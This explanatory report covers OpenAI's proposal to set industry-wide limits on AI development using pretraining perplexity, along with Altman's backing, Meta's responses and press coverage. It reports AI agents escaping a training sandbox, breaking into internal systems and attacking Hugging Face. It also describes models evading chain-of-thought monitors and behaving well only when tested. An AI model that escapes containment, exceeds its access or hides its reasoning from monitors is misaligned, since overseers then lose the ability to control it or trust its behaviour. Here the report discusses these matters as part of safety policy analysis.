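# Reactions to OpenAI's proposal to limit AI development by perplexity

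## What did OpenAI's chief scientist propose?

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT language models it runs on. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay on how to measure progress in AI and how the leading developers might agree to limit it. Pachocki (2026) disclosed how well OpenAI's models have predicted text since GPT-3.5, the model used in the first version of ChatGPT, and proposed that AI developers adopt "common limits" based partly on this measure. Each limit would be a level of development that every developer commits not to pass before reaching a stated safety milestone.

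The essay entered a debate that was about two months old. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had called in September for developers to slow down together, and Pachocki linked to that appeal. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German trade report, says the question of how to measure the pace had gone unanswered since then. Pachocki proposes using perplexity, a standard quantity in the training of language models that is unrelated to the AI search company of the same name.

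### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Developers train it in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model goes through an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable in future. All later training is called post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

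Perplexity, as Pachocki uses it, concerns pretraining only. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give a model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text that the model has not seen, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. For a text of N tokens:

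L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(next token)

perplexity = e^L

Here p(next token) is the probability the model gave to the token that followed, and the sum runs over all N tokens. L is the log-perplexity. Engineers also call it cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss, and newspapers often write "perplexity", although the figures OpenAI published are log-perplexities. Lower values are better for both measures. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

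Suppose a test text has only three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average is 1.03, so the perplexity is about 2.8. Dividing 1 by the perplexity gives 0.36, which is the geometric mean of the three probabilities (the cube root of their product). This is well below their ordinary average of 0.5 because the logarithm penalises low probabilities heavily. The token with a probability of 0.1 accounts for about three quarters of the total loss.

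Pachocki describes pretraining as the training of a "compressor", which is literally true. Ryan Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, provided that whoever decodes the text has the same model. Likely tokens therefore take fewer bits than surprising ones. The average number of bits per token over a whole text is the cross-entropy loss in base 2, and for long texts, practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of the total. A model that predicts text better therefore also compresses it better, and the loss measures both abilities.

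A measure like perplexity should track intelligence because predicting the next line of a program is much easier after working out what the program does. Pachocki goes further, writing that most AI techniques are *harnessing* intelligence that came from pretraining, even though AI might look from a distance like ordinary software, with separate techniques for separate abilities. He concludes that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress in compression. The proposal depends on this premise, which critics later disputed by pointing to how much models gain in post-training.

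### OpenAI's figures

A log-perplexity score depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI's test text, according to KIberblick, comes from the company's internal source code, and Raschka likewise describes it as held-out code, meaning code that the developers kept out of the training data. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese technology site DoNews, adds that the dataset is a fixed snapshot, so old and new models are tested on the same text. Private code is useful for testing because it is less likely to appear in training data gathered from the public web. But code is also much more predictable than ordinary prose, since opening brackets need closing ones and variable names recur. OpenAI's scores therefore don't directly measure how well its models would predict a novel or a conversation. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample is small,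 according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Raschka explains OpenAI's chart using natural logarithms, the default in most software for training models, but this explanation is his own and not OpenAI's. The base of the logarithm affects how the scores convert into probabilities. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 corresponds to an average (geometric mean) probability of about 37% per token. With base 2, it would be about 50%. The ranking of the models is the same either way.

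The table converts the main figures, assuming natural logarithms. The last column lists what Pachocki associates with each level, according to 杨.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability per token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to OpenAI's "o" series of reasoning models |
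| Models below 0.8 | under 0.80 | under 2.23 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to questions that researchers had considered for years |
| The next window | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot specify |

The rise from 37% to 47%, which separates a chatbot from a machine that solves open problems in mathematics, compounds because probabilities multiply along a text. The gap between 0.99 and 0.76 is 0.23 per token, so for a typical passage of 100 tokens the better model gives the true text a probability about e^23 times higher, or roughly ten billion times. The step from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the next window, would add another factor of about 1,100. The change looks more modest in terms of storage,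 where GPT-3.5 would need about 1.43 bits per token and the 0.76 model about 1.10, a saving of 23%. These conversions express the same small difference in different units and don't measure intelligence, so the size of a step on this scale is a poor guide to capability by itself.

There is a deeper reason for that. Some of the unpredictability in any text is beyond the reach of any model, because a programmer could have chosen another name for a variable and no amount of insight would reveal which. If H stands for this floor, then

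L = H + D

where D is the part of the loss that a better model could still remove. 杨 reports Pachocki's admission that nobody knows H, and that close to the floor a small fall in perplexity might go with a very large rise in intelligence. Suppose H were 0.6. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would then remove 44% of the avoidable loss. If H were 0.3, the same fall would remove only 15%. A regulator who saw only L could not tell the two cases apart.

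On Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, pretraining scores (lower is better) barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years in which OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. They dropped sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal OpenAI model scores lower still. Pachocki himself points to a steep acceleration in 2026, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' short digest of the essay.

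Pachocki's forecast for the 0.68–0.70 window extrapolates from this recent stretch, which is thin evidence for a specific threshold. The scores come from one company's models on one small test set, and he paired them with abilities after those abilities had appeared. He writes that he does not know what the next capabilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them today.

### The parts of the proposal

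The proposal takes up a single paragraph, which *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Pachocki words the proposal's two parts differently.

In the first he says that the leading developers should jointly try to establish norms for models in the 0.68–0.70 window. The norms would cover how to evaluate such models and how to "red-team" their safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, and red-teaming it means attacking it to find weak steps. The norms would also include shared transparency standards, so that developers disclose comparable information. Pachocki wants all this in place by the time anyone first uses such models. He writes "used" rather than "released", which probably includes internal use, since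 AI companies use new models in their own research before they sell them.

The second part is a series of common limits on development. Developers would commit not to go beyond the first limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" had reached a concrete milestone. A second limit would follow with its own milestone, and so on. His one example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the systems that read a model's written reasoning to detect bad behaviour. Developers would not be committing to a permanent stop, or to any particular speed between limits.

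Pachocki describes the basis for the limits in two ways, and both wordings mattered in the arguments that followed. He first says that the limits would rest on "perplexity and other measurements", and in the next sentence he speaks of "some key metric we can track across labs". The first phrase could include tests of finished models, with all the abilities that post-training adds, while the second sounds more like a single number. A valid objection to a limit on perplexity alone may not apply to a limit on several measurements.

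The word "our" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the field as a whole, every lab could proceed once one of them found a better monitor. If it refers to each developer separately, a company with poor monitoring would have to wait while its rivals moved on. Kaplan reads it the second way. In his summary, labs could each adopt the limits and hold to them until "their" ability to monitor AI was good enough. Pachocki's call for an industry standard is compatible with both readings.

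### Why Pachocki wants limits now

According to 杨, Pachocki observes that AI systems already supply ideas for pretraining algorithms and help with work on alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring. This can matter even before full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, by the Indian journalist Tasneem Kanchwala, reports a warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in model training as early as 2027. Pachocki's own wording is a little softer. In the digest by overfeed.news, which stays close to his text, he says that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He is giving the early end of a range, and he doesn't say how probable it is.

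This prospect also explains his choice of measure. If AI systems find more efficient ways to train, the same hardware will yield stronger models, and a fixed cap on inputs such as computing power would restrain them less each year. Log-perplexity measures the result of pretraining. Pachocki argues that a measure rooted in it could therefore serve as a shared benchmark however much of the research AI systems do.

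The rest of the answer concerns monitoring. Modern reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, a 6 September essay that laid the groundwork for the November one, Pachocki (2026) called monitoring these steps OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its models behave as intended. If training rewards a model only for its results, and not for what its written reasoning says, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning. Pachocki also reported in the essay that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing". Reasoning now mixes with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and as pretraining improves, they can do more without writing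 any reasoning down.

That last cause ties the monitoring problem to perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong user draganover (2026) collected evidence that the lower a model's perplexity after pretraining, the more the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The evidence is a correlation, but the mechanism is easy to see, since a monitor cannot read steps that a model never writes. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity, because the test scores the model's immediate prediction of a fixed text. The quantity that Pachocki wants to limit therefore tracks abilities that escape his company's main safety check, so it makes sense to require a successor to that check before going further. In the November essay, he expects today's main auditing methods to degrade further as perplexity falls. He also expects models to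 become more aware of when they are being tested or trained, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Pachocki had already written in his September essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had "shared safety bars", and said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own as needed. He did not yet propose a unit in which to set the bars.

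### What Pachocki left open

He did not say where the first limit should lie. The only future level he names is the 0.68–0.70 window, which he gives as a forecast of capabilities rather than a limit. In the norms for evaluation, he seems to assume that developers will build and use models in that range. The first limit could come before, inside or after the window, and these would be very different policies for a company whose models are already below 0.8.

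The November paragraph also lacks a start date and an enforcer. In September Pachocki had suggested that a network of third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety bars. The November paragraph includes only commitments by developers and an industry standard, with no penalty for breaking it and no procedure for deciding whether a milestone has been reached. A "successor" to chain-of-thought monitors could mean a research prototype or a system with a long record of catching real misbehaviour, and a developer in a hurry would have reason to prefer the first.

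The "other measurements" are unnamed, and the common yardstick does not yet exist. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, which competitors cannot use as a test unless OpenAI shares it. Companies also divide text into tokens in different ways, so their scores per token are not directly comparable. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledged that results from different datasets are hard to compare and asked the industry to develop methods for comparing them.

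Some of this vagueness was deliberate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the essay the day it appeared. But when Davidmanheim and others raised the problem of comparing scores, three of its defenders, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that the essay was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment would not be hard.

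## How did Sam Altman and OpenAI support the proposal?

On 22 November, the day the essay appeared, Sam Altman called it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" on X. In the post, which Mowshowitz reprints, Altman wrote that OpenAI was providing "a lot of transparency" into its pretraining progress and that he hoped the field could agree to common limits. He thought such an agreement would be "very wise" and help ensure safety and control. He also quoted the essay's paragraph proposing the limits. Reuters, in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), reported that the proposal had Altman's backing.

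Altman endorsed the idea of an agreement and the publication of OpenAI's figures. He did not name a level of perplexity or a date, nor did he say that OpenAI would stop at any level if its competitors carried on. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out the next morning, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that the essay Altman recommended did not specify these terms either.

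The text that Mowshowitz reprints under Altman's name ends with a sentence that seems to come from the quoted part of Pachocki's essay. The sentence is about the White House Accords, in which AI labs agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, and its writer believes that "a discussion about the use of perplexity can further these goals". A discussion is a much smaller request than a limit, and a lab could agree to it without giving up anything.

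Pachocki wrote that publishing the scores "took some consideration" because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Competitors cannot place their own models exactly on OpenAI's scale, but they can see when OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again and how quickly, which is useful for planning their own training runs. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed the disclosure and hoped other companies would follow.

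Other people around OpenAI also argued for the proposal. Davidmanheim, who criticised it on LessWrong, had the impression that accounts close to the company defended it quickly and at length. They may simply have had their arguments ready, because OpenAI says it has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

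### Altman's position before November

Altman had been calling for restraint across the industry since September. On 6 September, Pachocki asked for a slowdown in *An Alien Mind*. Altman reposted it and called it an important post, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, which cites Business Insider. On the same day, OpenAI published measurements of its AI agents' work, which showed that the company was rapidly automating its research. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human effort, up from less than one before June.

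Within a week, Altman told a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Later in September, he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for "common measurements" and protocols for reporting incidents.

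Pachocki's November essay proposed a candidate for the common measurement but left out the independent auditors. The Rupture Brief points out that neither this essay nor the one Altman co-wrote a week later includes outside checks. The omission is significant because nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its test.

### The essay of 30 November

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out the company's position at greater length on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman had told the New York Times on 18 November that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but that they differed on the risks and safeguards. This may be why their joint essay is so general.

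They believe AI should give people as much power as possible over their own lives and leave them in control of the future. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But in a passage Constantin quotes, they also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

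Their proposal rests on two principles, which the Canadian e-learning writer Stephen Downes quotes in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a short commentary with the same title as the essay. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of "saying there are no limits".

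Downes has a point about the first principle. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow, so no level of capability is permanently ruled out. But under the second principle, a lab that cannot show that its safeguards are good enough has to wait, however long that takes. Whether this would restrain anyone depends on who judges the evidence. If each lab judged its own safeguards, Downes would be close to right. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

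The proposed measure also doesn't match the first principle. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI *relative to people*, and they back perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". But a log-perplexity score doesn't compare a model with a human population, as an IQ score does for a person. It can show that a model at 0.70 predicts code better than a model at 0.76, but not how far either is ahead of a human programmer. To apply the principle, somebody would have to use other tests to establish which scores correspond to which lead over people, and then decide how large a lead is acceptable. Altman and Brockman leave that decision to society.

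Their position on the first threshold is close to Pachocki's. They write that the threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and like him, they don't give a number.

### The September pause

Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (a computing environment meant to isolate it). Constantin and The Rupture Brief both quote the phrase from the essay. The pause was already public when the essay appeared. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest item of 27 September that links to a report in The Verge, dates its start to 20 September.

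On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training because its agents had broken into internal research systems. It later restored the service with restrictions. The Next Web reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

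These episodes are good evidence that OpenAI can stop some of its work without waiting for rivals, but weaker evidence that it would keep to a common limit. In each case the company reacted to an escape, a break-in or signs of a specific danger. A common limit would require it to stop at a score chosen in advance, possibly when nothing had gone wrong and a competitor was catching up.

The cost of a pause is also difficult to judge. The Next Web describes what happened to OpenAI's GPUs, the processors that train and run its models, after the company moved Astra into more secure environments on 7 August. In the following week the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. It is possible to work out the rest from these figures. If A is the original Astra allocation and B the allocation for everything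 else, then

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and total use fell by only about 2%. If the September pause worked in a similar way, OpenAI lost time on its strongest models, but most of its hardware kept working on something else. Such a delay can still be expensive for a company that competes on having the best model.

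OpenAI had reasons besides the proposal to draw attention to its caution. The Rupture Brief reports that California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, six days before Pachocki's essay, alleging that OpenAI had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. The pause answers part of that accusation, but the incident that led to it is also an example of the problem.

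### Should one lab stop alone?

According to Stanciuc, Altman had said at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, and Pachocki has said the same. That position seems hard to reconcile with a limit that takes effect only when other labs accept it.

A common limit is compatible with each company's own standard if it adds to that standard instead of replacing it. A lab would then refuse to train a model it considered unsafe, regardless of what its rivals did, and the agreement would put it at less of a disadvantage for refusing. Pachocki took roughly this position in September, when he promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back scaling as needed but added that "broader interventions are required".

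Pachocki emphasised the agreement more in his interview with MIT Technology Review, published on 7 December. He told the interviewer, Will Douglas Heaven, that the scenario he feared most was an arms race on AI, and that "we must establish a stopping point". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI*, describes the same kind of conditional limit as his essay, although the phrase sounds more final than the successive limits there. Pachocki also said that breakthroughs, especially in pretraining, could come "over the next months", so he does not think the labs have long to negotiate.

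In Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), he argues against leaving the decision to individual companies because a company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology's future to whoever does not. But in the same interview he said the right approach is "to not train things that we cannot control", which sounds like a rule for every lab whether or not the others follow it.

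These two ideas would conflict if, for example, OpenAI concluded that it could not reliably monitor a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a competitor trained one anyway. Altman's remark at Dreamforce implies that OpenAI should still hold back, but the argument about handing over control implies that holding back could make the outcome worse. Pachocki had also given a reason to continue. He wrote in September that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI. That argument grows stronger as rivals advance. He warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness, but it makes OpenAI's decisions about what to train depend partly on what its competitors have built.

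How much an agreement could help depends on what the labs want. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that they genuinely want to slow down. If he is right, their situation resembles an assurance game, in which each player prefers to stop as long as the others stop too. The main obstacle is then doubt about the others, which a measure that everyone can check would largely remove. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by continuing even when the others have stopped, so an agreement also needs penalties. OpenAI has offered a measure but no penalties, which would be a reasonable start in the first situation but far too little in the second. Its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, but that doesn't show which situation the labs are in, because stopping alone hurts a lab in both. A better test would be whether a lab held back when its rivals had stopped and it had the chance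 to take the lead.

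## Was Alexandr Wang of Meta responding to it?

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was probably not responding to OpenAI's proposal. He posted an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on Sunday 22 November, the same day that Pachocki's essay appeared. Both men warned about AI that improves itself, and both wanted the whole industry to behave differently. But Wang was writing about a proof in pure mathematics, and there is no known reply from him to Pachocki or Altman.

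### Wang's argument

According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, Wang's essay starts in December 2024, when models began to get top marks on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Since then, Wang says, they have nearly solved coding and gained powerful abilities in cybersecurity and as agents. To him, the clearest sign of change is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced on 20 November that he had proved it with the company's model, Claude. The computer-checkable version originally ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*.

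Wang considers AI research far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so he expects models to be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". They would improve themselves in superhuman ways and speed up work in biology, weapons and economics. In *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him as saying that the remaining obstacles are "no longer intelligence" but specialised know-how, experimentation and "plumbing". By "plumbing", Wang presumably means connecting models to the tools and data they need.

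This is the weakest step in the argument. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model can quickly test thousands of approaches, but a new training method needs a trial on real hardware, which can take weeks and give an ambiguous result. Wang lists experimentation as an obstacle, but greater intelligence will not necessarily make the experiments run faster. Even if he is right that AI will automate the research, he could be wrong about how soon progress would become too fast for people to understand.

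Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. "Fully unconstrained" leaves open whether people could control self-improvement with some constraints, such as Pachocki's common limits, but Wang does not discuss any particular constraint.

He also accuses the industry of "lazy thinking". In the words Lichtenberg quotes, Wang criticises people who believe superintelligence is inevitable and "the only problem to solve is how to do it safely". He thinks they have skipped the question of what kind of future people want. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, takes "lazy thinking" to mean something close to the opposite, treating superintelligence as inevitable and leaving safety until later. Wang writes that society should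 not accept a "handover" to AI, and that technology that gives everyone more agency is possible. Achieving this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

Wang does not describe the alternative path. Faisal notes that Wang does not call for a halt, and Kanchwala points out that he does not say whether Meta is on the default path.

### Evidence for a connection

Wang could easily have read the proposal before he posted. X post IDs encode when each post was created, and they put Altman's endorsement of Pachocki's essay at about 17:12 UTC and Wang's post at about 22:50, more than five and a half hours later. But the Riemann proof was then only two days old, so the timing fits an essay about the proof equally well.

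Wang also wrote that mathematicians had completed the proof with the help of "an alien mind that we don't understand", which echoes the title of Pachocki's September essay, *An Alien Mind*. Wang may well have known the title, since Altman had reposted the essay and the press had covered it. But people had compared AI to alien minds for years before either man did, and the phrase was an obvious one for a machine that had just solved a famous problem. Even a deliberate allusion would be to the September warning, not the November proposal.

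Wang's silence about OpenAI is weak evidence that he wasn't responding to its proposal, because he avoided naming competitors. Kanchwala notes that he also didn't name who wrote the proof at the centre of his essay. The stronger evidence is that he described the proof at length but did not mention any measure of progress, threshold or agreement between labs.

Wang's premise that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle also conflicts with Pachocki's forecast for the next stage of pretraining. If Wang is right, the labs may already have models clever enough to start the process he fears, and a limit at some lower perplexity could come too late. If he were replying to Pachocki, he would have had good reason to mention this disagreement.

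Lichtenberg wrote in Fortune that Wang's essay was "riffing on" the Riemann proof. Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026), in Newsweek, makes the same connection. Neither article mentions Pachocki's proposal.

Wang's use of the word "handover" suggests a different context. Altman had rejected a handover four days earlier, and Mowshowitz describes a wider argument that week about "handoverism", the view that people should, or inevitably will, give AI power over the future. Many critics accused Anthropic of planning for this, and Amodei replied at length. The argument continued in December, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, praised OpenAI's essay on keeping people in control. Wang was taking a side in this debate, whether or not he had read about perplexity that day.

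Wang had also made a similar appeal long before the proposal. On 13 September the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 (Gelonghui) carried a statement by him in *Meta首席AI官：AI能力加速发展，行业需审慎前行* (2026). He said that capabilities were growing quickly and that alignment work had to keep up. People should be able to trust powerful AI to pursue their goals without unwanted side effects, he said, and achieving this would require the whole industry to act cautiously. His November request to the industry therefore need not have been prompted by OpenAI.

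The claim that Wang urged a "controlled" approach to AI is probably a paraphrase, since the word doesn't appear in his quoted remarks. Sunil (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, quotes him as saying that the industry had to start thinking about "how we progress thoughtfully". The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) similarly reports him asking people to be thoughtful about the future they want. "Controlled" implies that somebody sets the pace, whereas a lab could consider its own progress thoughtful without accepting any outside limit.

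### How people received the essay

Lichtenberg reports that The Next Web counted more than 8 million views of Wang's post in its first half day. Commentators on both the left and the right were alarmed. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called the post "f—ing madness" and said elected officials should do everything they could to stop the leading labs. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly listed earlier warnings from inside the industry and asked how many more it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction".

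Some politicians used the essay to argue for legislation. Faisal reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it within hours and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Cory Booker asked Congress the same day to rein in the race to recursive self-improvement. Ansari is a co-sponsor of a bill that would freeze work on models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new federal department writes safety rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Unlike Pachocki's limit, the bill's limit would be imposed on the labs by Congress and based on computation instead of perplexity.

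Wang replied to Favreau about five and a half hours after posting the essay. He said that his warning was not unique and that the path he had described was not inevitable. He also said that Meta was investing more in safety every day and had rigorous processes to make each step safe. As examples of its restraint, he said that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model by months and that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had called on all labs to use "the vast majority of compute" for serving people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

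This reply says more about Meta's policy than the essay does. Wang defended Meta by citing a decision it had made alone and appealing to other labs to make similar ones. Both points came from a September statement in which Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. Wang did not propose government intervention, which Favreau had asked for, or an agreement between labs, which OpenAI had proposed earlier that day.

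### Zuckerberg's case for acting alone

Zuckerberg posted that statement on X on 15 September, days after Amodei asked companies and countries to slow down together. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argued that every lab has the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe pace, and can do so by itself. AI companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

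*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as writing that labs have a strong reason to make models more aligned, because people will not want agents that ignore their instructions or work against them. His example was Muse, an AI agent that Meta had released earlier that month. Meta had held it back for several months over safety and security concerns, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would".

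This argument has advantages over a shared limit. A lab that acts alone does not have to wait for its rivals or agree with them on a measure, and it cannot use their delay as an excuse. The argument also fits Zuckerberg's wider view of AI. In an August essay that Giella quotes, he objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. He wanted to deliver superintelligence to everyone instead.

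If Zuckerberg is right about the incentives, each lab does best by moving at a safe pace whatever the others do. The labs would then have no coordination problem, unlike players in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

Customers, however, can punish only what they notice. They will abandon an agent that deletes their files, but they can't easily detect a model that behaves well only when people are watching. They have even less influence over a model that a lab uses only for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin. Liability works best for harms that a court can trace and a company can afford to pay for. If AI escaped human control altogether, there might be no working court to hear the case, and no company could pay for the damage. Zuckerberg's incentives are therefore weaker for the outcome Wang describes than for ordinary product failures.

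The Muse delay has a similar limitation. It shows that Meta will postpone a release even when that puts it at some disadvantage, but Pachocki's limits would apply earlier, to model development. A company can postpone a launch while training the next model at full speed.

Zuckerberg's request about computing power is relevant to recursive self-improvement, but it concerns the share that goes to AI research, not the amount. Suppose a company cuts that share from 50% to 20% while tripling its total computing power. Research then receives 3 × 20% = 60% of the original total, up from 50%. This matters for a company growing as fast as Meta. Lichtenberg reports that Meta raised the lower end of its planned capital spending for 2026 from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October, largely for AI infrastructure.

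### Has Meta's position changed?

Meta's tone has changed. Faisal calls Wang's essay the first public statement by the head of Meta's superintelligence effort that humanity may not be able to stay in control. In August, Zuckerberg complained that AI developers' discussions were "filled with doom". Three months later, Wang warned that the next year would have great consequences for the future of the world.

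The two men's views are hard to reconcile. If customers and liability already push every lab towards a safe pace, the industry's default path should be reasonably safe, but Wang thinks it leads towards a handover. Both could be right if the labs have good incentives but misunderstand them, in which case better leadership might be enough. Wang does put much of the blame on lazy thinking and says that leadership matters more than ever. But if the labs are racing because each fears falling behind, wiser leaders would face the same pressure and would need some assurance about what their rivals were doing.

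Wang's call for the "whole industry" to act differently could mean that companies should agree to change course together or that each should do so by itself. His reply to Favreau suggests the second meaning, which is also Zuckerberg's. By early December neither man had publicly withdrawn Meta's objection to a coordinated slowdown. The clearest change since September is a small one in wording. Zuckerberg had asked for "the significant majority" of computing power to go towards serving people, and Wang retold this as "the vast majority".

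## How did the press report the proposal?

The first news reports described the idea of a common limit accurately, but they relied heavily on Pachocki and Altman and gave readers little help in judging the proposal. Some later coverage credited other labs with positions those labs had not taken.

### The first reports

Reuters quoted only Pachocki and Altman in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. It included no rival's position and none of OpenAI's scores, and it did not mention that perplexity leaves out post-training. It reported that Pachocki wanted an industry standard to specify a first limit but did not say that he had yet to name a level or a date, so a reader could easily assume that he had a number in mind.

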